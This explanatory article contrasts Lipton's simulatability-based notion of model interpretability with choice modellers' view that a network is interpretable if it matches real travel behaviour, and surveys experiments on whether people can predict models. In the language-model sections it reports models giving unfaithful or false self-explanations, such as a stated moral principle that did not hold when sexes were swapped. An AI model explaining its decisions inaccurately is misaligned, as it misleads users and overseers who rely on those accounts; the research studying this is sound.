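# Two meanings of interpretability for neural networks: simulatable by a person, or true to the mechanism behind behaviour

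## Lipton's account and the models in dispute

In machine learning, interpretability loosely means whatever lets people understand a model or learn something from it, beyond checking how often its predictions are correct. The word comes up most often in discussions of neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using thousands of numerical weights that a training algorithm has tuned to data. People who disagree about whether a network is interpretable often have different properties in mind, so their claims may not contradict each other.

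Researchers can disagree about whether a network that predicts how people travel to work is interpretable, because they use the word in different ways. Some mean that a person could work through the model's arithmetic unaided, and they will say no because the network is too large. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis: Extracting Complete Economic Information for Interpretation* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2018) gives an example with 25 inputs, seven hidden layers of 100 units each and five output options, which has about 63,700 adjustable numbers. Other researchers, who model human choices, mean that the model comes close to the real process behind those choices. They have to study commuters rather than weights to judge this, and they may well say yes. Using this second meaning, *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis: A Statistical Learning Theory Perspective* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,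 2018) found networks more interpretable than a standard statistical model in most of the simulated scenarios.

Both groups refer readers to Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), but only one of the two meanings appears in it.

### Choice models and the softmax formula

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a set, such as car or bus, or one route or another. These models have been the standard tool for studying individual choices for more than fifty years, as Salvadé and Hillel (2026) note in *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions*. The analyst gives each option a utility, a score for how attractive it is to the person choosing. In the simplest version, the utility is a weighted sum of the option's features.

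In an invented example, each minute of travel has a weight of −0.04 and each pound of cost has a weight of −0.2. A constant of 3 for the car and 2 for the bus represents everything else about them. A 25-minute drive that costs £5 then has a utility of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and a 40-minute bus ride that costs £2 has a utility of 2 − 1.6 − 0.4 = 0.

The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If v_k is the utility of option k, the probability of choosing it is

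P_k = exp(v_k) / Σ_j exp(v_j),

where the sum runs over all the options. Here exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the car gets 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73 and the bus gets 0.27. Only the difference between utilities matters. Scores of 11 and 10 would give the same result.

Choice modellers derive the formula from a theory of behaviour called random utility. The theory assumes that each person picks the option with the highest total utility, but the analyst sees only part of that total. The rest is an error term, which covers measurement error and unrecorded influences on the choice. If the error terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve with a long right tail (the extreme value type I, or Gumbel, distribution), then the probability that option k has the highest total utility is exactly the softmax expression. This is the logit model, and a different assumption about the errors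 gives a different model, such as the probit.

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice, software minimises the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the option each person took. In the example, someone who drives adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged, and someone who takes the bus, to which the model assigned a low probability, adds 1.31.

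### A network as a learned utility function

In a logit model, the analyst decides in advance how time and cost enter the utility, whether as straight lines, logarithms or something more elaborate. A neural network learns that form from data. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants and replaces any negative result with zero. The last layer outputs one number per option, and the same softmax formula turns those numbers into probabilities.

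Since the final step is identical, Wang, Wang and Zhao treat the numbers that enter the softmax as utilities. They rely on a 1974 lemma by the economist Daniel McFadden that links the softmax formula to Gumbel errors. They describe a logit model as a neural network with no hidden layers, and say the two differ only in how they specify utility. The algebra is correct, but it holds for any classifier that ends in a softmax, including one that sorts photographs, so on its own it is not evidence that commuters weigh their options.

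The hand-worked example took four multiplications. The network with seven hidden layers needs 63,000 for one commuter, before adding 705 constants. It has 25 × 100 weights leading into the first hidden layer, 100 × 100 between each of the six pairs of neighbouring hidden layers and 100 × 5 at the end. Every input can also feed into every utility, so the price of driving may enter the score of the bus directly, which the simple weighted sum rules out.

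Several models combine a logit choice model with a neural network. *L-MNL* splits the utility into a part that the analyst writes down and a part that a network learns. According to the survey of this work in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026), *TasteNet-MNL* keeps the logit form but uses a network to compute each person's weights from their characteristics, and *ResLogit* adds a network to the logit utility. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020) also combine a choice model with a network in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, and their definition of interpretability provides the contrast with Lipton's simulatability.

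That definition also depends on the data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produces the data. Here, that is the way people actually choose. Choice modellers write s\*(x) for the true probability that a person in circumstances x picks a given option, and s(x) for the fitted model's estimate of it. They treat each recorded choice as a draw from the true probability, like the toss of a weighted coin. A survey records only the choices, not the probabilities behind them, so researchers can compare s with s\* only in a simulation.

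### What planners read off a choice model

Transport researchers usually fit these models to learn how people would respond if a toll went up or a train got faster, not just to make predictions. Most of that information comes from two quantities.

One is the elasticity, the percentage change in a choice probability when an input rises by one per cent, or (∂s/∂x) × (x/s). In the logit model, the derivative of the car's probability with respect to its own cost is the cost weight times P(1 − P), here −0.2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about −0.039 per pound. Multiplying by 5/0.73 gives an elasticity of −0.27. If driving cost one per cent more, the probability of driving would fall by about 0.27 per cent.

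The other is the value of travel time, the amount of money a traveller would pay to save a given amount of time. It is the derivative of the choice probability with respect to time, divided by its derivative with respect to cost. In the logit example the factor P(1 − P) cancels, leaving 0.04/0.2, which is 20 pence a minute or £12 an hour. Wang, Wang and Zhao negate the ratio to get the change in cost that would offset one extra minute. Planners use the value of travel time to price the hours that a new road or rail line would save.

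With the logit model, a planner can calculate the value of time directly from two weights. A large network has no such pair, but the relation it defines between cost, time and probability is smooth enough for software to compute the derivatives, and the formulas apply unchanged. Wang, Wang and colleagues base their whole case on this. They argue that nearly everything of economic interest follows from the choice probability function, so the analyst can ignore the individual weights. They add that studying those weights would achieve little, since a network has tens of thousands of them and different sets of weights can produce the same function.

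The logit model and the network can produce the same economic quantities, and a reader could reasonably call both interpretable. Whether the network's quantities are believable is a separate question. Lipton's paper, which is cited in support, addresses other questions.

### Lipton's complaint

Lipton first made the argument in 2015, as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post on the data-science site KDnuggets. Lipton was disputing a popular claim that simple models such as logistic regression are interpretable while neural networks are black boxes. Lipton pointed out that anyone can measure the accuracy of any model, yet people call only some models interpretable, so interpretability had to be something other than accuracy.

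The 2016 workshop paper extended the complaint to the research literature, where authors repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton allowed that everyone might agree on an unwritten definition. Otherwise, the term had no settled meaning, and claims made with it had a "quasi-scientific character". The literature suggested that the meaning was not settled, since authors wanted interpretability for different reasons and ascribed it to different properties, some of which conflicted. Lipton (2018), a revised version for *Communications of the ACM*, kept the taxonomy and the conclusions.

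The paper deals only with supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict known labels from examples. Standard scores for such models are calculated from only the predictions and the true labels. Lipton reasoned that people who already have those scores but still ask for an interpretation must care about something the scores leave out. He found five such aims in the literature.

Trust is the most common reason for wanting interpretability, and perhaps the least clear. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Trust might instead mean that people feel at ease with a model, or that they are willing to hand control to it. In that case it matters which examples the model gets wrong. Relying on a model that errs only where humans also err adds no mistakes, but a model that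 fails on cases humans find easy needs supervision.

Lipton next discussed causality. Supervised models learn associations, and researchers hope to infer something about the natural world from these associations, such as when a regression shows a strong link between smoking and lung cancer. Lipton cautioned that an unobserved cause may be responsible for both associated variables, so an interpretation can offer at most a hypothesis for scientists to test.

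Lipton used "transferability" to mean that a model should keep working when conditions change. The paper's example is a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatics would have lost the care that had lowered their risk. The same problem arises whenever planners use a commuting model to predict travel at a fare that no operator has yet charged.

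Informativeness is the aim of telling a human decision-maker something useful besides the output. Lipton's analogy is a student who asks an adviser where to send a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't do much with the answer. A diagnosis model could point a doctor to similar past cases, and the doctor might learn from them without learning anything about how the model works.

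The last goal Lipton listed is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts use models to predict who will reoffend, and high accuracy gives little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race. Lipton also discussed the "right to explanation" that some readers found in new European Union rules. To serve that purpose, an explanation would have to set out reasoning that the person affected could contest and perhaps show to be false.

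### Three levels of transparency

These five are reasons for wanting interpretability. Lipton separately discussed the properties that might provide it, and divided them into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else users can learn from the model. He conceded that the division isn't absolute, because some post-hoc techniques are meant to show what the parameters do.

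Transparency at the level of the whole model is simulatability. A person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This is easy for the two-option logit example, but a single forecast from the network with seven hidden layers would take about 175 hours at ten seconds per multiplication. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition leave only a few orders of magnitude to argue over. Lipton also noted that a large model may need little work for one prediction. A decision tree may have a vast number of branches while any single case follows a short path through them, so there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a prediction.

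No family of models is therefore inherently transparent. A linear model with enough inputs, a long enough list of rules or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The KDnuggets post describes a hypothetical linear model that diagnoses diabetes from a million features, each contributing a little evidence. A summary that named only the three or four most prominent features would poorly describe what the model did.

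Decomposability is transparency at the level of a model's parts, so each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. In the logit example, the weight on cost is the utility that a traveller loses with each pound, but a weight in the fourth hidden layer of a network has no such explanation. Lipton warned against trusting even the simple case too far, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Inputs must also be meaningful in themselves, which disqualifies models that use heavily engineered features.

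Lipton used the term algorithmic transparency for transparency at the level of the training algorithm. For a linear model, it can be proved that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. The ordinary logit model has this advantage because its fitting problem has a single lowest point, whereas a network's fitting problem does not. Wang, Wang and Zhao describe how training from different starting weights can produce very different models that predict about equally well, so it is unclear which one an analyst should interpret. Lipton ended his discussion of transparency by noting that people "exhibit none of these forms of transparency".

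### Post-hoc interpretation and its weak point

Lipton suggested that if humans count as interpretable, it must be because they can explain their decisions afterwards, even though the processes by which they decide and explain may well be distinct. Developers can get similar explanations from an opaque model after it is built, without changing the model or losing accuracy.

The paper describes several kinds of post-hoc explanation. One is to train a second model to produce verbal explanations. In the example Lipton cites, one model learned to choose actions and another learned to describe its strategy, using human players' explanations of their own moves as training data. Nothing in that procedure ties the explanations to the system's actual decisions, however plausible they sound. Another kind is visualisation, such as plots that place similar items close together, or images altered to excite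 a chosen unit in the network. A third kind explains a single prediction locally. A saliency map shows which pixels of an image would most change the output if altered, and a related method fits a small linear model to the large one's behaviour near a single case. A prediction can also be explained by example, by listing the past cases that the model's internal representation places nearest, much as doctors refer to case studies.

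Local explanations are directly relevant to choice models. A saliency map shows the derivative of a network's output with respect to each input, and an elasticity is the same derivative rescaled into percentages, as Wang, Wang and colleagues point out. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. Likewise, a network's elasticity at a fare of £2.00 may differ greatly from its elasticity at £2.10. A linear model, by contrast, describes one relationship for the whole range of inputs.

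The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds a sharper criticism to the workshop paper's argument. Researchers had discussed whether explanations should take the form of text or pictures, but had avoided asking what makes an explanation correct. Some simply asked people which explanations they preferred. In both versions, Lipton warned that a developer who tunes explanations to please their readers may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading accounts. He compared this to hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" can hide discrimination.

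Lipton concluded from the taxonomy that any claim that a model is interpretable should fix a specific definition. If the claim is about transparency, its author can show the property directly. If it is about post-hoc interpretation, the author should state a clear objective and give evidence that the method meets it. Whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, as has long been claimed, therefore depends on the definition. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but to match a network's accuracy they often need elaborate hand-made features, which make them less decomposable. Lipton granted that linear models have the better record for studying the natural world, but knew of no theoretical reason why they must. He also warned against giving up predictive power for transparency when the demand for transparency is only a prejudice against new methods.

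### The definition that is not on Lipton's list

When Lipton writes of understanding a mechanism, he means the one "by which the model works", that is, the model's own computations. No part of his taxonomy makes a model interpretable because it matches the process that produced the data, so a network could be transparent in Lipton's sense and still be quite wrong about commuters.

The idea that interpretability means closeness to true behaviour comes from choice modellers and does not appear in the Lipton paper they cite. Wang, Mo and Zhao (journal version in *Transportation Research Part B*, 2021) cite Lipton only for the point that the word is ambiguous. They consider simulatability as one meaning but adopt another, which is how well a model approximates the "true probabilistic behavioral mechanism". They class this as a form of post-hoc interpretation and accept that several definitions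 can coexist. Their approach is consistent with Lipton's demand that authors say what they mean by interpretability.

The definition predates the 2020 paper. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated August 2019, proposed measuring interpretability by the interpretation loss, the average squared gap between s\* and s. They listed Lipton's simulatability, decomposability, algorithmic transparency and post-hoc interpretability, and classed their own measure as post-hoc. They restricted it to economic information and said that other definitions were possible.

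The label "post-hoc" is only partly right. Computing an elasticity from a finished network fits Lipton's description well, since it draws information out of a model without explaining how the model works. Closeness to s\*, however, is a relation between the model and the world, and it would hold or fail even if nobody extracted anything. It seems more like an answer to the question Lipton accused the literature of dodging, which is what would make the extracted information correct. An elasticity is correct if travellers actually respond that way. This answer is a real contribution, but it fits poorly with Lipton's starting observation that interpretability must be something other than accuracy, because a model whose probabilities all match the true ones is primarily an accurate model.

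Two of the aims in Lipton's paper come closest to Wang, Mo and Zhao's definition of interpretability. Causality covers the hope of learning about the natural world, including people's travel habits, through a model. Informativeness covers what a planner gains from a good estimate of the value of time. But Lipton counted both among the reasons for seeking interpretability, whereas Wang, Mo and Zhao in effect use such an aim as the definition, so a model that serves it counts as interpretable for that reason alone.

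Later authors have not agreed on what "interpretability" means. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three levels of transparency and calls the concept ill-defined. Of fifteen practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself and its inner workings. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that existing definitions, including Lipton's, provide no formal way to verify that a model is interpretable. In their proposal, a user's ability to predict the model's output is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient.

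*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) avoids the clash by using two terms. It uses "interpretability" mainly for the form of a model, including how easily someone can compute or approximate it, and "explainability" for the model's scientific content, which it treats as an independent matter. One could then call a small logit model interpretable, and call a network explainable if it tracks commuters' behaviour faithfully. Choice modellers have not adopted this distinction, and they do not all share the definition of Wang, Mo and Zhao either. For Salvadé and Hillel, a model has intrinsic interpretability when the analyst knows the full mathematical form of its utility function over the whole range of inputs, so a standard neural network lacks it even if its probabilities are perfect.

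## First view: a person can work through the model

A person who can run a model by hand can check what it does without relying on someone else's account. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a defence lawyer whose client was scored by a risk-assessment model. The lawyer may want to verify the calculation and argue about how much the score would change if the facts about the client were slightly different.

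Suppose the score comes from a linear model with five inputs (the numbers are invented). The model adds 0.6 for each previous conviction, 0.9 for each missed court date and 0.7 if another charge is pending. It subtracts 0.2 for each year at the same address, 0.3 for each year in work and a constant of 1. A total above zero means "high risk". A client with three convictions, one missed date, no pending charge, four years at one address and two years in work gets 1.8 + 0.9 + 0 − 0.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.3, which is high risk. If the lawyer then finds that one conviction belongs to someone else with the same name, the total falls to −0.3 and the label changes.

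To do this, the lawyer needed the client's record, six numbers and some arithmetic. The lawyer would have had to trust a verbal account from the developer, because it could have sounded plausible without being faithful to the model. Anyone who does the arithmetic can catch a developer who misdescribes the model.

A readable model also lets people foresee some of its errors. If the pneumonia model that Lipton discusses had been a short list of weights, a doctor could have noticed the negative weight on asthma before the model affected any patient's care. Testing the model on past records would not have exposed the problem.

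The lawyer can't learn from the arithmetic whether 0.6 per conviction is the right weight, because that depends on how people behave after release. People can also game a model whose output they can foresee. Lipton notes that FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one input to such a score, by regularly asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, even though this doesn't make them better able to repay.

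### Counting the steps

Lipton's two measures of simulatability are the total size of the model and the work needed for one prediction. They often increase together. The table gives both for the lawyer's linear model, a decision tree and a network.

| Model | Size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 5 inputs | 6 numbers | 5 multiplications, 5 additions |
| Full decision tree, depth 4 | 15 questions, 16 end points | 4 comparisons |
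| Network, 20 inputs, 5 hidden layers of 100 units, 1 output | 42,100 weights, 501 constants | 42,100 multiplications, 42,100 additions, 500 comparisons with zero |

Each branching point in the tree is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the client has more than two convictions, so a full tree of depth four has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 questions. Counting the weights in this example's network layer by layer, as for the commuting network, gives 2,000 + 40,000 + 100 = 42,100.

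At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would take 50 seconds to calculate the linear score and 117 hours, or about three working weeks, to run the network. Someone who makes one mistake in every thousand multiplications would get about one linear score in 200 wrong, but would make about 42 mistakes in a single run of the network. Not every mistake would change the network's final answer, but the person couldn't easily tell which ones did.

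In the linear model and the network, one prediction can involve every number in the model. In a tree, each answer rules out a branch, so a single case needs only 4 of the 15 questions. The gap widens quickly with depth. A full tree of depth 20 has more than a million questions, but a single case needs only 20. The amount of work can also vary between inputs to the same tree. In an example from Slack and colleagues, one input reaches its answer at depth five after 17 basic operations, and another at depth ten after 32.

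Which measure matters depends on what the person wants to do. A lawyer contesting one decision can follow 20 questions and check each answer against the client's record. A regulator who wants to predict where the tree will make errors may have to read all million.

These counts also support Lipton's point that no family of models is inherently simulatable. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of three units needs only 18 multiplications, whereas a linear model with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000. This is why people often consider a linear model more interpretable if it was fitted with the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Rules can also be too long to simulate. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", which is well defined but which no human could meaningfully process.

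### What people manage with small models

Counting steps can estimate how hard a model is to work through, but only an experiment can show whether people succeed. Researchers use two main tests, which draw on a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant has already seen or worked out the output for one input, and predicts the output after that input is changed.

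In both tests the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations for an image classifier, applies this rule to photographs of birds. A participant who identifies the bird correctly still fails if the classifier picked a different species.

Slack and colleagues ran both tests on models that people could work through in full. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a real effort. Each participant saw three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability) and a tiny neural network with three units per layer. The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two to five inputs, and labelled the inputs only with letters so that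 participants couldn't use outside knowledge.

For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet, multiplying across each line and then adding the results. They then saw the same input with one value changed and had to give the new answer. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for a fresh calculation. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on either task.

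| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with the trees by a wide margin. Their answers for the network on changed inputs were statistically no better than guesses. Slack and colleagues call a model "locally interpretable" only if people can do both tasks, so the tree and the logistic regression qualified and the network did not. However, the gap between logistic regression and the network on the original input could easily have been due to chance. The researchers suggest this was because the two worksheets were so similar.

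The score for logistic regression is surprisingly low for a model so often cited as interpretable. Over a third of participants got the wrong answer, even though the calculation had at most five multiplications and they had a worksheet to guide them. Slack and colleagues suspect that some did not understand the task. The last line of the worksheet may also have made it harder, since it used an exponential to turn the total into a probability. A practised reader would skip that step, because the answer is "yes" exactly when the total is zero or more.

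Slack and colleagues predicted that longer calculations would take people more time and cause more mistakes. Time did rise with the number of operations, and some participants spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell with length only for the trees. Participants could not cope with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, counting steps such as looking up a value. No tree or linear model in the experiment was that long, so the results cannot separate the effect of length from that of using a network. They leave open whether people would find a compact network easier than a huge linear model, as Lipton's argument implies. Slack and colleagues also cite six earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues, who gave 900 people sets of logical rules. More complicated rules slowed people down but had no clear effect on accuracy.

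Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the output of a small neural network from six attributes of a wine or a mushroom. On some trials, participants saw a simpler model that imitated the network, either a decision tree or a list of linear weights. This model agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the cases shown. Participants never saw the network's own weights.

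People predicted the network correctly 79 per cent of the time for mushrooms and 75 per cent for wine when they could see the tree, but the same group scored 64 per cent for both when they couldn't. Showing the weights did not significantly improve accuracy over hiding them, apparently because people found weights easier to remember. For wine, participants who had studied the weights scored 72 per cent from memory, against 64 per cent for those who had studied the tree. For mushrooms, where the relationships are less linear, people scored only 66 per cent even when they could see the weights.

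Bin Rawshan and colleagues also reversed the counterfactual test by asking participants to change one attribute so that the network's answer would flip. On the wine data, people who had studied weights succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, compared with 27 per cent for those who had studied a tree. The advantage that trees had in Slack and colleagues' experiment therefore does not hold for every data set or task.

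### When nobody can run the model

Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has about eight billion weights and uses nearly all of them to produce each word or part of a word. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 2,500 years to calculate one word. For language models, researchers have therefore kept the prediction test but dropped the hand calculation. They measure how much an explanation improves a person's accuracy at predicting what the model will do. The explanation usually comes from the model itself, either as step-by-step reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or as a justification afterwards.

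Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and the researchers based others on pragmatics, the study of how context and expectations shape meaning. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car, or "all birds" might become "some birds". Other changes added a relevant fact or denied an assumption in the original question.

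The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest gain in accuracy, six percentage points, came on follow-ups with an added fact. On follow-ups written by language models, accuracy hardly changed and in one set fell slightly. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but acknowledge that a study of this size has little power to detect small effects.

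The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 applied in the follow-up, such as the existence of a free school lunch programme. But one volunteer was misled by an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

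The same researchers also used language models as stand-ins for human readers and found much larger gains, of about 30 percentage points for a weaker stand-in and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may be an artefact of the procedure, which let a stand-in decline to guess when it lacked information. Explanations may therefore have led to more guesses as well as better ones. On the questions that people also answered, the stand-ins' predictions matched the people's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, so the stand-ins' gains are weak evidence that people would gain too.

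Stand-ins are cheap, though, and several larger experiments rely on them entirely. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two features. Since an easy case leaves little room for improvement, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

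normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a stand-in is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, its normalised gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, or 4 to 11 percentage points. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five stand-ins made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

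Mayne and colleagues then checked whether the explanations were informative about the particular model by replacing each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and by 1.7 to 4.3 points for other families. Mayne and colleagues treat this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the gain remained after the swap, so a stand-in could have got it from any sensible defence of the same answer.

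Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage. Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning raised a stand-in's accuracy by 24 percentage points when the stand-in predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage that would help predict any model's answers.

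The style of the explanation mattered less than its content. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer, in a fixed template, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about two points. Justifications produced after the answer raised accuracy by three to four points, far less than step-by-step reasoning did. In the earlier experiment on yes-or-no questions, the two had worked about equally well for stand-ins, so the ranking depends on the task.

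Whether explanations help at all may depend on the task. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two of Alibaba's Qwen models did not help any of five stand-ins. After further training, the models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, but many of these claims were false. They helped the weaker stand-ins but misled the stronger ones. The paper suggests that Mayne and colleagues may have found a benefit because they used different tasks.

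### Stand-ins that bypass the explanation

A stand-in may also score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They had four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. They selected cases so that the classifier was right in half of them. A stand-in that ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5.

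In one condition, the stand-ins received only a task description and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still scored above 0.7 on several data sets. A score of 0.7 requires a stand-in to reproduce at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Presumably the same cases are difficult for both.

The explanations added little because general knowledge already provided so much. Poché and colleagues tried explanations based on influential words, on written reasons and on broader concepts inside the classifier. Three of the stand-ins did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth did worse. The quality of an explanation could also make no difference. For a classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to terms such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another gave only academic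 terms, such as "Professor", as evidence against the label, yet both methods averaged 0.712.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" prevents the stand-in from succeeding on general knowledge alone, but Poché and colleagues showed that it also creates a new shortcut. They made up an explanation that only revealed the real name of each class, for instance by pairing Class_0 with "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier reached its decisions.

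These stand-ins were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they worked without extended reasoning on tasks that were probably familiar from training. Larger models may behave differently. Explanations helped more on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, and Poché and colleagues do not conclude that stand-ins always ignore explanations. They recommend using unfamiliar tasks, including more cases where the classifier errs, comparing several stand-ins and always testing an empty explanation. Without such checks, a high score from a stand-in may not reflect the explanation, let alone what a person would understand from it.

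### How long is reasonable, and for whom?

Another objection to simulatability is that "reasonable time" has no fixed length. Lipton thought this left little to argue about, and the earlier counts support his view, since any limit between a minute and four days would separate the lawyer's linear model from the network. The vagueness matters only for models between those two, and for these a researcher can set the limit before the experiment.

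Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular user, who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited capacity for computation. To be interpretable, the model must combine those concepts only in ways that the user can work through. Researchers can then replace a vague claim of interpretability with one they can test, such as that nurses can work out a given score in two minutes.

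Results depend heavily on which users are tested. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed what they call a straightforward comprehension screening, almost as many as they kept. Their accuracy figures therefore describe people who had already shown they could read the displays. Experience does not reliably predict who will do well. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a test of 25 people, from novices to experts, on models that add up the separate effects of inputs and pairs of inputs. With one of the two model types, people who rated themselves as more expert did not score higher, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage.

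Simulatability depends on the reader, but researchers can measure it for a given group, just as they can measure whether a text is readable for adults or for children. Who must be able to run the model depends on the use. The defendant in the lawyer's case is protected as long as somebody on the defence side can do the sum. A hospital that wants its nurses to foresee a model's errors needs a more demanding standard, and would have to test nurses.

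### Predicting without running the model

A harder objection is that the experiments with language models test something other than Lipton's definition. Running a model and predicting its output are separate skills. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, participants got 60 per cent of answers right when they stepped through the network on a worksheet, but only 54 per cent when they predicted the result of a small change. Stepping through the network evidently gave them little sense of how it behaved.

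That result also weakens the case for running models by hand. With a laptop and the network's weights, a lawyer could quickly recompute a score and try as many changed inputs as necessary, which would be enough to check the score and contest an error in the client's record. With the short linear model, however, the lawyer can see from the weights alone which facts matter and by how much, without guessing which changes to try.

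People can also predict what a model will do without knowing how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines, each with a highlighted stretch, and asked which of two classes an AI system would choose. The correct answer depended on whether the line had a peak or a valley at a particular place. There was no real AI system; the researchers chose the rule themselves, so they knew exactly where the highlighting should be and could shift it by a set amount.

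After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants with accurate highlighting correctly predicted an average of 69.0 per cent of the next 20 answers. When the highlighting overlapped the right place by 85, 70 or 55 per cent, the average fell to 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent respectively. Even with accurate highlighting, some participants stayed close to 50 per cent, while others did very well. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group could name the pattern afterwards, and some participants who predicted well described the wrong one.

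Baer and colleagues respond by treating prediction as a minimal requirement. If an explanation cannot help people predict a system in a controlled task where they have no other information, it is unlikely to help them in practice. Slack and colleagues likewise describe their tasks as a lower bound. On this view, failing the test counts against a claim of interpretability, but passing does not establish it, since even a model that always gave the same answer would pass. Careful design can make a pass more informative. Subtracting the score participants get without an explanation removes the effect of lucky guesses and common sense, and including many of the model's mistakes stops participants from succeeding just by solving the task themselves.

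However, better design does not restore the independence that the lawyer had. Someone who predicts a language model from its own explanation relies on an account they cannot check against the calculation, and in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, at least one in 20 such explanations misled every stand-in that used it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's "utility", which is whether it helps people achieve their goals, from whether it reflects the model's computation. Predicting the model better with an explanation is evidence of its utility.

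## Second view: the model matches the process that generates behaviour

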